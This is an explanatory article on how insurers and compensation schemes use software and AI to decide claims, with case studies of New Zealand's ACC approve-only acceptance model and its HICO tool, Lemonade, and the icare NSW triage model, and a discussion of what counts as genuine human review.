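# Automated insurance and workers' compensation decisions before court, and when a person should review them

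## How a claim is decided before anyone goes to court

An insurance claim is a request for payment, treatment or another benefit under an insurance policy or a compensation scheme. The person who makes it, called the claimant, may be a policyholder, a patient, an injured worker or someone whom a policyholder has injured. Insurers decide most claims themselves, without a judge or mediator. Traditionally, an adjuster, who is an employee or agent of the insurer, investigates and decides the claim, but software now does much of this work. Some programs only sort incoming documents, while others take a claim from receipt to outcome without staff involvement, which the industry calls straight-through processing.

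Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect a dispute before anyone files suit, and sometimes before the insurer has decided whether the claim is covered, according to *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026), a Claims Journal article for claims staff and lawyers.

### One injury, several possible claims

Suppose a courier on shift stops at a red light and the car behind runs into her. She injures her shoulder and cannot lift parcels for six weeks. In most of the United States, this accident could give her three claims, and a different organisation would make the first decision on each.

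Her main claim is for workers' compensation, which covers her treatment and part of her lost wages after a work injury. It requires no proof of fault and usually replaces the right to sue the employer. The employer's insurer or a third-party administrator normally makes the first decision. Third-party administrators are companies that handle claims for insurers and for large employers that pay their own claims. In a few states, a public fund does this work. New Zealand has a public insurer for injuries at work and elsewhere, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which lets software accept straightforward claims.

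She may also claim on her own policy, such as her health insurance if the compensation insurer refuses to cover her treatment, or her car insurance if the other driver was uninsured. Her own insurer decides these claims first, and it owes her whatever the contract promises.

Her position against the other driver's insurer is weaker, because she has no contract with it. That insurer decides whether its customer was at fault and how much to offer her. If she dislikes the offer, she generally has to sue the driver. But this claim can include pain and suffering, which workers' compensation does not pay for. The workers' compensation insurer can usually recover its own costs from the driver's side, which is called subrogation.

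### From report to notice

The compensation claim begins with intake. The courier or her employer reports the injury by form, telephone or app, and software records the date, employer, body part and type of accident as data. *Artificial Intelligence in Workers' Compensation* (Savych and Thumula, 2025), a study for the Workers Compensation Research Institute, describes tools that collect these details through digital forms or in conversation with the person reporting. Intake decides nothing formally, but an error here, such as a wrong date, carries into every later step, and some of those steps involve no person. Health insurers have the further difficulty that they lack direct access to patients' records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare (Stanford Health Policy, *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, 2026).

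The insurer next checks coverage: whether the policy was in force on the day of the accident, whether the courier was an employee or a contractor, and whether she reported the accident in time. Software can compare her report with the policy record in seconds, and this is the first step where it can decide the outcome. If the dates do not match, the insurer may refuse the claim without anyone considering her shoulder.

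A claim that passes goes to triage, where the insurer sorts claims by expected complexity, cost or risk to decide how to handle each one. In Savych and Thumula's example, a program could recognise a "medical-only" claim (one with no lost work days), book an appointment at a clinic in the insurer's network, calculate the initial compensation and draft the letter to the employee. Triaging such a claim nearly amounts to deciding it. The courier has lost six weeks of work, so her claim would more likely go to an adjuster.

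To investigate a claim, the adjuster speaks to the people involved, collects medical records and considers whether the injury fits the accident. Some of the people Savych and Thumula interviewed mentioned claim files of more than 100,000 words. Software that summarizes such a file also determines much of what the adjuster reads. Other programs compare the injury with the claimant's occupation and flag inconsistencies as possible fraud, so staff look only at the flagged claims. A flag does not necessarily lead to refusal, but it can delay payment while investigators look into the claim.

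When the courier's doctor asks for a scan, the insurer may carry out utilization review, a check on whether requested or delivered treatment is necessary. When this check happens before treatment, it is called prior authorization. Software can match the request to a guideline and either approve it immediately or mark it for refusal.

If the insurer accepts the claim, it must work out the payment. Many US states set the weekly benefit for a worker who is temporarily unable to work at two-thirds of the average weekly wage, up to a maximum. The courier would receive $600 a week if her recorded wage is $900. If that record omits $150 of regular weekly overtime, she should receive $700, and she loses about $600 over six weeks even though the program calculated correctly. Pain and suffering has no such formula, so the insurer has to estimate its value in the claim against the other driver, with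 or without software.

The last step is the notice, which software can also write and send. A refusal, reduction, termination or fraud finding against the claimant is called an adverse decision. The notice is often the claimant's only information about how the insurer reached that decision, and it may not explain this clearly. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) say that patients file few appeals against health insurers' refusals partly because they find the refusals hard to understand.

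After accepting a claim, insurers keep checking bills against the treatment plan, and each new request for treatment starts a smaller version of the same sequence. The courier could get coverage in March and receive an adverse decision about physiotherapy in May.

If the insurer decides against her, she can usually ask it to reconsider (an internal appeal). Depending on the type of claim, she may then seek external review by a body independent of the insurer, or another form of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), such as mediation. Workers' compensation disputes commonly go to a hearing before a state agency or a specialised tribunal. She would usually go to an ordinary court only after these steps, except in the claim against the other driver, where she can sue once negotiation fails.

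### Rules, trained models and generative models

The software used in this sequence reaches its outputs in very different ways. The oldest kind follows rules that people write by hand. For example, one rule might refuse a claim if the policy ended before the date of injury, and another might pay a bill if it is below a set amount and the treatment is on a list. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone with access to the rules can trace it. But a rule can't detect that its facts are wrong or that its author didn't anticipate the case.

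Statistical models are based on patterns in past claims. A generalized linear model, one of the simpler types, gives each fact about a claim a weight, adds the weighted facts and converts the sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a worker will still be off work after three months, a common conversion is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the sum and p is the probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives about 88%. More complex models replace the sum with a calculation that is harder to inspect. Both kinds produce a score, and someone at the insurer still has to choose the score at which a claim goes to a nurse, an investigator or automatic payment.

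What a model predicts depends on what the past claims recorded. A model trained on how long injured people took to recover predicts recovery time, though it may be wrong. If it learns from the insurer's own earlier decisions instead, it predicts what the insurer would have done, and Stanford Health Policy notes that such training locks in the flaws of those decisions.

Generative models can summarise a medical file, extract a diagnosis from a scanned letter or draft a notice. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, told US regulators at a meeting in August 2026 that such output can sound confident when it is wrong, according to minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their work. Imsirovic separately discussed "agentic" AI, which works through a series of steps towards a goal,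 looking things up, updating records and moving a claim along. Unlike a model that only writes a summary, an agentic system may have acted on an error before a person sees it.

### How much the software decides

How much a program decides is separate from how it works. A one-line hand-written rule can refuse a claim by itself, while a very capable generative model may only summarise the file for an adjuster. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, based on a survey of 93 insurers by regulators in 16 states between October 2024 and January 2025, gives the clearest definitions of how much a program decides. In "support", a model provides information without suggesting any action. In "augmentation", it suggests an answer and a person decides. In "automation", no person intervenes when the decision is carried out.

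The line between recommending and deciding is less clear than these definitions suggest. Suppose a program recommends refusing the courier's scan, and an employee approves forty such recommendations in an hour without opening a file. Although a person formally made the decision, it is more accurate to call it automated. An automated decision is any outcome that software fixes or that a person approves without examining the claim. The employee gave sign-off, which is formal approval. Human review requires someone with the evidence, time and authority to change the outcome. Imsirovic put much the same test to the regulators, asking whether a reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question a result. A survey that asks insurers to classify their own models will not show whether employees review claims or only sign off on them.

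### How many insurers use it

The best US figures come from four NAIC surveys, each covering one line of insurance. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) compile the results in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*. Their 84% total for health insurers counts only current users, while their totals for the other lines include companies that plan to use AI or are exploring it. The comparable health figure is 92%, from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), written on behalf of the regulators who ran the survey. The figures for current use in claims work come from Mondaq (2022) for car insurers and *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) for home insurers. The health figure below counts the 31 of 93 companies that told the NAIC they already had AI in production for deciding claims.

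| Line of insurance | Survey year | Companies | Use, plan or explore AI for any purpose | Already use AI in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 70% |
| Home | 2022–23 | 194 | 70% | 54% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | not reported |
| Health | 2024–25 | 93 | 92% | 33% |

These rows are hard to compare. The car survey predates ChatGPT, and InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* reported that Humphreys has acknowledged that the gap between surveys skews the comparison. The life and health surveys also counted generalized linear models as AI, while the car and home surveys did not. A larger problem is that the health survey excluded hand-written rules, such as scorecards and point tables that map facts to outcomes in a fixed way, and the other surveys used similar definitions. An insurer could therefore refuse thousands of claims a year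 by fixed rules and truthfully report that it uses no AI.

Insurers' use of AI in claims varies by line of insurance. Among car insurers, 96 reported using models to inform adjusters, 58 to assign claims, 55 to estimate losses from images and 50 to determine settlement amounts. Only two home insurers used models to set settlement amounts. Gaffney does not explain the difference, but it may be partly because car repairs are more standardised than house repairs. Home insurers mostly used AI for subrogation and triage (44 companies each), and over 60% of those models recommended an action to a person.

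Health insurers are more willing to automate approvals than denials. Of the 76 surveyed companies that sell individual plans, 29 had AI in production to review prior authorization requests for approval, and four used it to review them for denial. One company wrote that its model either approved a request or sent it to a person, and was never meant to deny requests. The counts are rough, since elsewhere in the same survey only 18 companies reported having any prior authorization AI in production. Mello and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 37% of insurers use AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims, but those percentages appear to include companies that expected to start within a year. Counting only companies with AI in production, the figures would be about 19% and 33%.

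The health survey also asked what share of each company's models ran without human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered 0%, another 27 answered 5% or less, and three gave figures of 20% or more. This is the most direct evidence available on the degree of automation, and it suggests that most health insurers keep a person somewhere in most processes. But the evidence is limited because the percentages count models rather than decisions. One program that pays routine claims may produce more decisions than all of an insurer's other models combined. One respondent reasonably complained that the question was "very poorly worded" and asked whether to answer by number of decisions or by their impact.

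None of the four surveys covers workers' compensation. Savych and Thumula come closest, with interviews of 34 people in leadership roles at 20 organisations. This was a convenience sample, chosen from people the researchers could readily reach and not at random. Ten worked for insurers or third-party administrators, ten for state agencies, nine for service providers and two for large employers; three were worker advocates. Savych and Thumula warn that the interviews do not measure how widely the tools are used. Some interviewees described tools in use and others described hopes, so the researchers present every example as aspirational. The study is good evidence of what the industry thinks software could do at each step, but it probably leans towards the benefits because so few interviewees were worker advocates.

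The study cites a survey of a convenience sample of 1,013 claims adjusters, in which 32% said they used AI in their work in 2024–2025. It also cites a 2020 Deloitte survey of experts, who thought that 70 to 80% of workers' compensation claims could be highly automated.

More recent information is mostly anecdotal. In August 2026, Imsirovic told the regulators that agentic AI in insurance remained mostly in early pilots, and that insurers' most consistent answer about oversight was that a human is in the loop. Imsirovic based most of this on conversations and had seen little documentation. By then, twelve states were testing a standard set of questions for examining insurers' AI. In November, California's insurance department was still asking insurers how they use AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

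## Systems that approve claims automatically and send the rest to staff

One health insurer in the NAIC survey had a model that either approved a request or sent it to a person. New Zealand's ACC has decided claims in much the same way since September 2018, and some statutes now permit automation only for approvals. ACC receives about two million claims a year. Before it adopted this system, it accepted over 96% of them, about 90% without asking for more information, according to a technical report it released shortly before launch (ACC, 2018).

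Staff used to process every claim by hand. ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) describes about 69 employees handling roughly 8,000 claims a day. A complete claim for an injury outside work took about 30 seconds, and one for a work injury took two and a half minutes. At that pace, staff often did little more than sign claims off, so the software did not replace careful examination of every claim.

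### From claim form to acceptance

A doctor, physiotherapist or other provider files the claim on a standard form. Hand-written rules pick out specialist claims, such as those for hearing loss, mental injury or injuries caused by medical treatment, and send them to staff. These make up about 5% of new claims.

For the remaining claims, a statistical model scores how likely each diagnosis is to be accepted, and the system compares the score with a threshold set by ACC. If the score is above the threshold, the system can accept the claim. If it is well below, the claim goes to staff. Claims just below the threshold go to a second model, which estimates complexity, meaning mainly the likely cost of treatment and rehabilitation. The system accepts the simple ones because investigating them would cost more than paying them.

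Business rules make the final decision and can override both models. A form can list up to ten diagnoses, and if any of them falls below the threshold, the whole claim goes to staff. In ACC's example, the model would probably accept an ankle sprain alone, but a claim for an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning would go to staff.

The system cannot decline a claim. An employee who receives a held claim can accept it, ask for more information or decline it. ACC can revisit cover after accepting a claim whenever new information arrives.

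### How the score works

The model is a logistic regression, a generalized linear model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The program looks up a number in a table for each fact on the form, adds these numbers, and converts the sum into a probability with the formula from the previous section.

Suppose the courier had her accident in New Zealand, and the entries for her shoulder sprain and other details added up to 5.5, giving a score of 99.6%. If she reported the injury late and that took 1.2 off the sum, her score would drop to 98.7%. These entries are invented, but in ACC's tests a threshold of 99.09% accepted 80% of diagnoses and one of 97.73% accepted 90%. Her late claim would go to staff under the first threshold and be approved automatically under the second.

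Diagnosis contributes more to the score than all the other inputs combined. The provider's past acceptance rate, the delay in filing, the place of the accident, the time since ACC last declined a claim from the same person and certain words in the accident description have roughly equal influence. Age has the least. ACC left out gender and ethnicity.

The tables cover more than 80,000 diagnoses, many of them rare. If ACC had seen a diagnosis fewer than 30 times, or accepted it fewer than 20 times, it set the entry to −1234.5. No combination of other facts can offset a number that low, so a person always decides the claim. This rule is a crude but sensible way to prevent automatic approvals based on little evidence.

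ACC considered hand-written rules, which became unwieldy with more than a couple of inputs, and methods such as neural networks, which were slightly more accurate but hard to interpret. With logistic regression, ACC can show which facts raised or lowered a score.

ACC built the model from 12 million claims filed between 2010 and 2016. Where ACC had revised a decision, it used the latest one. It raised the proportion of declined claims in the data from 4% to 15% so that they would have enough influence on the model. The privacy assessment says the model "predicts organisation behaviour", so a high score does not prove that a claim is valid.

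### What a lower threshold costs

ACC tested possible thresholds on a tenth of the claims from the last six months of 2016. The first four columns below are ACC's figures. The last column, calculated from them, shows the proportion later declined among only the diagnoses that each step adds.

| Diagnoses accepted automatically | Score threshold | Number accepted | Later declined | Declined among those added |
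|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.91% | 12,840 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 20% | 99.87% | 25,680 | 13 | 0.09% |
| 30% | 99.83% | 38,519 | 24 | 0.09% |
| 40% | 99.78% | 51,359 | 42 | 0.14% |
| 50% | 99.71% | 64,199 | 60 | 0.14% |
| 60% | 99.60% | 77,039 | 87 | 0.21% |
| 70% | 99.43% | 89,879 | 132 | 0.35% |
| 80% | 99.09% | 102,718 | 218 | 0.67% |
| 90% | 97.73% | 115,558 | 409 | 1.49% |

At the 90% setting, ACC later declined 409 of 115,558 diagnoses, or 0.35%. The rate was much higher among the 12,840 diagnoses added by moving from 80% to 90%, of which ACC later declined 191, or about 1.5%. The 1.5% is the relevant rate for choosing between the two settings, because the other diagnoses are accepted at both.

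These figures count diagnoses, not claims, and a claim can have several. They also overstate the model's mistakes because, according to ACC, most of the later declines resulted from information that arrived after registration, such as a changed diagnosis.

To find the model's genuine errors, an expert at ACC reviewed 329 claims that the model would have accepted but ACC had declined. The expert set aside 200, for example because the business rules would have caught them first, agreed with the refusal in 119, and thought ACC should have accepted the other ten. Genuine errors were more common among low-scoring claims, making up 20 of the 27 in the lowest-scoring group and 8 of the 42 in the highest. The 191 extra declines therefore probably include a larger proportion of genuine errors than the 409 as a whole. The ten wrongly refused claims are too few to estimate how often staff erred, but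 they show that some of the decisions the model learned from were wrong.

### What happened after launch

ACC began by automatically accepting 70% of non-specialist claims. Its internal reviews, released with ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), show that this put considerable pressure on the staff who assessed the rest. Because the automatic decisions looked accurate, ACC lowered the probability threshold for acceptance after four weeks and again in early 2019, when acceptance reached 90%. It raised the target acceptance rate to 95% during the Covid-19 lockdown, reduced it to 93% afterwards and had returned it to 95% by December 2020. The reviewers then advised against lowering the threshold further. Both staff workload and measured error influenced these settings.

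When ACC signed a government charter on algorithms, it reported in *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience* that it automatically approved 92% of "general cover claims". That figure excludes specialist claims and covers only the decision on cover, before which staff may have corrected or completed the form. About 60% of all claims went from filing to a decision without staff involvement in 2019, and about 65% in 2020.

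Each week staff recheck about 650 claims that the system has accepted. By October 2019 they had checked 37,000 and found seven that ACC should have declined, or 0.02%. ACC's consultants had advised rebuilding the models if errors exceeded 30 in 20,000, and no period had more than five errors. In most of the errors, the form described an event too slight to cause the injury, a mismatch the system cannot detect.

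The audit is good evidence that the system rarely accepts claims that look wrong on paper, but it can't detect false details on a convincing form. It also covers only accepted claims, so it doesn't show whether the system held claims unnecessarily or whether staff then refused any by mistake.

### Bias tests and the argument over transparency

Before launch, ACC compared results by gender and ethnicity. Staff had historically accepted 97.0% of claims from Māori and 97.6% from Europeans. In the model test, the rates were 97.5% and 97.7%, and those for men and women differed by 0.1 percentage points. ACC also found no observable correlation between the model's inputs and either gender or ethnicity. After launch, the system automatically accepted around 90% of claims from every ethnic group, with a slightly higher rate of 92% for Asian claimants.

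These results make a large disparity in automatic acceptance unlikely. But when nearly all claims are accepted, a small difference in acceptance rates can be a large relative difference in refusal rates. The historical figures imply that staff refused 3.0% of Māori claims and 2.4% of European claims, making the refusal rate a quarter higher for Māori. Different injuries could explain some of that difference. Similar acceptance rates also don't establish similar accuracy, which would require checking whether valid claims from each group were equally likely to be held or refused.

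University of Otago researchers had already asked ACC to explain an earlier tool, which predicted which claimants needed help and how long their claims would last. Scoop's *ACC's computer-aided decision-making questioned* (2017) reported that they asked how accurate the tool was and whether ACC could explain it well enough for people to appeal. They also warned that staff guided by a fairly accurate system could slip into "autopilot".

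ACC published much more about the 2018 system, but Warren Forster, a Dunedin barrister and researcher who advocates for claimants, wanted more work done before it went nationwide. In the Otago Daily Times article *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*, Forster called the data on refusals inaccurate and disputed that claimants had consented to the use of that data. ACC replied that the system could not decline anyone, and that experts had built it and tested it for bias.

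Forster had some grounds for both complaints. ACC itself removed several kinds of claim from the data because its records marked them as declined when they might be valid. Its technical report relied on the signature on the claim form for consent, while its privacy assessment relied mainly on a rule that permits statistical use of health information. The assessment also concluded that ACC had no legal duty to tell past claimants about the analysis.

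Claimants can get their scores as part of their claim file, which is more than many insurers offer, but they may not be able to see everything behind a score. The privacy assessment advised ACC always to consider refusing requests for a provider's refusal history, because disclosure could harm the provider's business. In 2022, ACC refused a request for all the business rules and modelling documents on the grounds that it was too much work, and released a selection instead.

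### What approve-only systems leave open

The case for approve-only automation is that its mistakes do claimants little harm. The insurer pays for any claim the system wrongly accepts, and claimants whose claims are wrongly held for staff have to wait. ACC expected the delay to be "a day or so" and noted that few patients have a second appointment the next day.

The delay may be longer than that for some people. In the first year, the average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5, even though the share approved within an hour rose from less than 20% to 65%. If those figures describe the same claims, the other 35% must have averaged about 35 hours. That average may be high only because the easy claims had left the group, so it doesn't prove that difficult claims became slower. But an insurer could report faster decisions overall while people with the most complicated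 injuries wait as long as before, or longer.

Knowing that the system held a claim may also influence the employee who reviews it. ACC hides the scores from staff because they are irrelevant to whether a claim deserves cover, but staff can still infer that the system did not accept the claim. Suppose ACC would refuse 40 of every 1,000 claims. If the system accepts 900, including only about three that ACC would have refused, the other 37 are among the 100 held claims. An employee who used to refuse one claim in 25 would now refuse more than one in three, and could easily come to expect a problem in each file. ACC's 2019 and 2020 reviews did not test for this. ACC could test for it by mixing some high-scoring claims into the held ones and checking whether staff refuse them more often than before.

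Past refusals also affect new claims. The model learned from ACC's earlier decisions, so if staff were too strict about a certain injury, it will tend to hold claims for that injury. A recent refusal lowers the score of the same person's next claim, mainly to catch duplicates. A provider's record of refusals lowers the scores of all its patients' claims, including ordinary ones. ACC regularly updates the provider figures, so if closer checking of a provider's claims leads to more refusals, those refusals could lower the scores further. But the record may also reflect something useful, such as incomplete forms.

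In the complexity model, days off work and past payments both raise the expected cost of a claim. If two claims are equally doubtful, the system may therefore approve the cheaper one automatically and send the more expensive one to staff. That is reasonable for an insurer deciding where to use staff time, but it means that the claimants with the most at stake are the most likely to wait.

### Lemonade's automated claims

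Lemonade, a US company that sells home, renters, car, pet and life insurance through an app, automates a smaller proportion of its claims. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to the US securities regulator, states that at the end of that year it automated "roughly 55%" of claims from start to finish, processing them instantly or almost instantly. A chatbot called AI Jim took the first report of a loss 96% of the time. The chatbot passes claims to staff if it lacks authority to settle them or identifies concerns.

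This resembles ACC's arrangement, but the report does not define an automated claim or state whether the 55% includes refusals. A program that instantly refuses a claim because it falls below the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) would also process it from start to finish, so the figure can't be read as an automatic approval rate. The figure also doesn't show how much of the money Lemonade pays out goes through the automated process, since small claims may make up most of the 55%.

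The comparison with ACC is also limited because ACC's system decides only whether an injury has cover, under a no-fault scheme that accepts nearly everyone. Before paying a claim for a stolen laptop, Lemonade also has to decide what the laptop was worth and what the policy covers. In its report, Lemonade warns investors that its algorithms could cause it to overpay claims, and lists wrongly handled refusals among the risks to the business.

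### ACC's newer tools

ACC's recent AI projects concern people whose claims it has already accepted. In November 2025, RNZ's *ACC's use of AI to help decide who gets help shocks advocate* reported that ACC was using AI to help decide which long-term claimants should return to work. A record number of people, about 25,000, had been receiving compensation for a year or more, and the responsible minister had told ACC to reduce the number. Libatique's *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern* reported that ACC aimed to move 11,675 people off long-term compensation in the year to June 2026, up from 8,000 the year before. Forster objected that the plans focused on moving people off compensation rather than on rehabilitation. ACC replied that the AI identified people who might benefit from a further review to make sure they had the right support.

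Internal documents later described one tool, Highly Influenceable Claims Outcomes (HICO), more specifically as a way to identify claims that clinical advisers could suspend quickly (Bradley, *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, 2026). HICO uses Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read medical notes, letters, scans and transcripts of conversations with case managers. ACC began a trial in October 2025 and put the tool into regular use in June 2026. It covers people with minor injuries, such as sprains, who have received weekly compensation for at least 50 days.

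During the trial, HICO had to label each claim "suspend", "client on track" or "cannot assess", and claims labelled "suspend" went to staff. ACC nevertheless maintains that the tool makes no recommendations and only flags claims for a person to review. The first version flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, and staff who checked these flags found false positives. ACC then changed the instructions and settled on a version that flagged about half the claims it examined. ACC has withheld the wording of those instructions.

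With HICO, advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of claims, compared with about 15% under manual review. ACC wanted to increase suspensions, so the tool did what ACC intended. But the increase could have come from better selection of claims or from pressure on the reviewers, and the comparison cannot show which. ACC told staff to ask the adviser "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which assumes the answer. A separate prepared question was more neutral, asking whether the clinical evidence supported a link. A fairer test would give advisers a mix of flagged and unflagged claims without telling them which were flagged. ACC's risk assessment acknowledged that staff could rely on the tool too much. It found no unfairness by gender, age or ethnicity in the trial, but some age groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

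The tool arrived during a steep rise in letters telling claimants that ACC was suspending an entitlement. ACC sent 26,305 in 2024, 54,139 in 2025 and 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026, according to *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026). HICO can explain very little of this rise. The number of letters had already doubled in 2025, and HICO had flagged only about 2,100 claims since June, which is about 3% of the 2026 letters even if every flag had led to one. Michael Frampton, a deputy chief executive of ACC, attributed the increase partly to a new practice of sending the letter when a medical certificate expires.

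Frampton said that half of the flagged claims had ended with no change. In the other half, ACC had increased, modified or suspended the person's entitlements, but Frampton could not say how many fell into each group.

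## Sorting injured workers by the attention they are expected to need

An insurer can handle an injured worker's claim badly even if it pays everything she asks for. Triage often doesn't lead to a refusal, but it determines whether she gets a case manager, how soon the case manager calls her, and how closely staff watch her claim afterwards. A case manager keeps in touch with the worker, her doctor and her employer, arranges treatment, and plans her return to work. ACC's cover system sends doubtful claims to staff, whereas this kind of triage tries to predict which claims will need much staff time, including claims that nobody doubts.

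### icare's five segments

Insurance and Care NSW (icare) is the public agency that runs the main workers' compensation scheme for private employers in New South Wales, Australia. About 60,000 claims a year lead to payments. On 1 January 2018, icare introduced a new way of handling claims and gave nearly all new claims to one company, EML. Five companies had previously shared the work. An algorithm, with some review by specialist staff, placed each claim in one of five segments. It ran when the worker or employer lodged the claim, so it had only basic details.

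Return-to-work rates then fell, and in February 2019 the state's insurance regulator, SIRA, began a review. The consulting firm EY examined the claims model for the review. The table below draws on EY's *Compliance and Performance Review of the Nominal Insurer* (2019). "Nominal Insurer" is the scheme's legal name. The last two columns come from EY's check of individual files.

| Segment | Intended for | Target claims per case manager | Estimated share of claims | Files checked | Later moved to more support |
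|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | Recovery within 2 weeks | No case manager | 60% | 48 | 34 |
| Guide | Recovery in 2 to 4 weeks | No case manager | 20% | 21 | 13 |
| Support | Risk of more than 6 weeks off work | 65 | 15% | 17 | 1 |
| Specialised | Complex injuries, deaths, traumatic events | 35 | 4% | 19 | 0 |
| Care | Injuries needing extreme support | Not known | 1% | 0 | – |

The definitions leave a gap between four and six weeks. The courier from the first section, who could not lift parcels for six weeks, would have been a borderline case even if the algorithm had predicted her recovery perfectly. But her shoulder injury might look like an ordinary sprain on a claim form, so suppose the algorithm put her in Empower.

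Software would then write her injury management plan, approve low-risk treatment and pay invoices that satisfied a set of rules. Over the life of the claim she would deal with several employees, and no particular one would be responsible for noticing if her tendon turned out to be torn. EML would probably accept her claim provisionally, which in 2018 allowed up to 12 weeks of wage payments and A$7,500 of treatment before the insurer had to decide whether it was liable. icare expected most claims in the two lightest segments to end within those limits.

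### What EY found in the files

EY studied icare's documents and compared the 2018 claims data with earlier years. Three experienced reviewers, one of them from SIRA, assessed 122 claim files using a questionnaire of about 170 questions. They found that about 40% of the files had started in the wrong segment and later moved to one with more support. Among the 105 files with a recorded first placement, 48 moved to a segment with more support and one moved to a segment with less.

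Claims that started in Empower took 90 days on average to move to the right segment, although Empower was for people who were expected to recover in two weeks. Four took more than 250 days. Claims that started in Guide took 32 days on average.

The 40% is not an error rate for the whole scheme, because EY selected files across a range of injuries and absences, from less than a week to more than 26 weeks, and most involved time off work. Long absences are therefore much more common in the sample than in the scheme. The figure also depends on hindsight, because some sprains turn out to be tears that nobody could have identified from the form. But it leaves out claims that stayed in too light a segment because nobody moved them, so it could understate the problem among the workers in the sample.

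The sorting worked well when the form already showed that a claim would be difficult. Of the 20 psychological injury claims in the sample, 18 went straight to Specialised.

SIRA's data showed the effect on recovery. Among workers who had lost time, the proportion back at work after 13 weeks fell from 85% in March 2018 to 75% in December. icare's own measure had recovered by December, but it included people who needed treatment and never stopped working, and their share of claims had grown. For example, if 75 of 100 workers who lost time are back at work, including another 100 who never stopped working raises the rate to 87.5%, even though nobody has returned sooner. Recording errors also affected the data, though EY thought they were unlikely to explain the whole fall.

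### How much of the failure came from the algorithm

Janet Dore (2019), who led SIRA's review, concluded in *Independent reviewer report on the Nominal Insurer* that the new claims model was the "primary driver" of the scheme's decline. Dore analysed 155 submissions. In 73 of them, people complained that claims had no assigned case manager, and in 50 they complained about automatic triage. One submission described a claim that stayed in the light segments for up to ten months. The worker's need for surgery emerged within weeks of a specialist taking over the claim. Dore argued that automated sorting would miss individual circumstances without extensive trial and error, which icare should ideally have finished before launch.

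icare accepted the recommendations that it had the power to carry out, but its chief executive, John Nagle, said that the report omitted key facts and that "the voice of injured workers was largely absent" (*icare challenges critical report* has the full reply). Nagle had a point, in that many of the complaints Dore quoted came from employers and their brokers. But Dore also drew on union submissions and a survey of return-to-work outcomes, and Nagle himself conceded that icare had underestimated some of the challenges of implementation.

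"The claims model" covered more than an algorithm, however. EML was about 40 full-time staff short of its budget in November 2018, and icare had encouraged it to hire for customer service skills over experience with injury claims. Only 1% of EML's potential pay depended on getting people back to work. Provisional acceptance made investigating a claim less urgent, and the committees that should have monitored EML were not fully in place by late 2018. icare made these changes at about the same time, so no comparison isolates the algorithm's effect. Some of the wrong placements may also have been the specialists' mistakes, since software alone placed only about 70% of the files that EY checked.

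EY judged that case management had harmed the outcome in six of the 20 psychological injury claims, even though nearly all of them had started in the right segment.

The state's separate scheme for public employees gives another reason not to blame triage for all the problems. In April 2021, a parliamentary committee attributed losses in both schemes largely to a collapse in return-to-work rates that followed icare's new claims model, according to an excerpt on the blog North Coast Voices. But the public scheme had kept its arrangements from before icare took over in 2015 instead of adopting that model, and its performance also declined significantly between 2015 and 2019, according to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Workers compensation claims management* (2024). The Audit Office attributes the public scheme's more recent problems largely to a rise in psychological injury claims.

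The sharp fall in early 2018 still suggests that the new model was a major cause in the private scheme. The most plausible explanation is that poor sorting produced many of the errors and the rest of the model made them harmful. If someone had called every Empower worker after two weeks, the same wrong placements might have set workers back by days instead of months.

### Too little scrutiny as well as too little help

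icare had not set out to be harsh. It wanted a less adversarial scheme, and EY found that EML often paid without asking enough questions. Employers had raised concerns in 31 of the 122 files, and in 17 of those EML accepted the claim without investigating the concerns thoroughly. In 22 files, EML paid for non-surgical treatment with too little scrutiny. Some workers had several MRI scans only days apart. Overall, the reviewers thought that the decision on liability was correct in only 70% of files. These are judgements by claims specialists, and a treating doctor might disagree about which scans were unnecessary.

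The lack of active case management contributed to both problems. The same case manager might have noticed that a worker needed surgery and asked why she had two scans in a week. A worker who moves to a higher segment therefore gets more help but is also questioned more.

### What replaced the model

In April 2019, icare replaced the algorithm's simple linear model with one based on decision trees. GovTech Review's *Case study* (2020) describes the new model as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of past claims. The model used 96 data points per claim and was 15% more accurate than its predecessor. SAS, which supplied the software, wrote the article and did not explain how it measured accuracy.

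Changing who got a case manager probably mattered more. icare merged the two lightest segments and limited the new segment to workers who were predicted to be off work for up to two weeks and had no other risk factors. In a submission to a later inquiry, icare (2021) said this segment received about 30% of all claims. The two segments without case managers had originally received about 80%.

Staff now check each placement, and icare reported that they agree with the software 80% of the time. Staff therefore sometimes override it, but their agreement doesn't prove that the remaining placements are right. A better test would be to count the workers in the light segment who stay off work longer than predicted. In August 2020, the average claim in that segment was 70 days old, down from 94 the previous November, though some of these workers were back at work and only finishing physiotherapy.

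icare also reviewed more than 17,000 claims individually and credited this work with raising the 13-week return-to-work rate by three percentage points after September 2019. Other changes happened in the same period, so the gain may not be due to the reviews alone.

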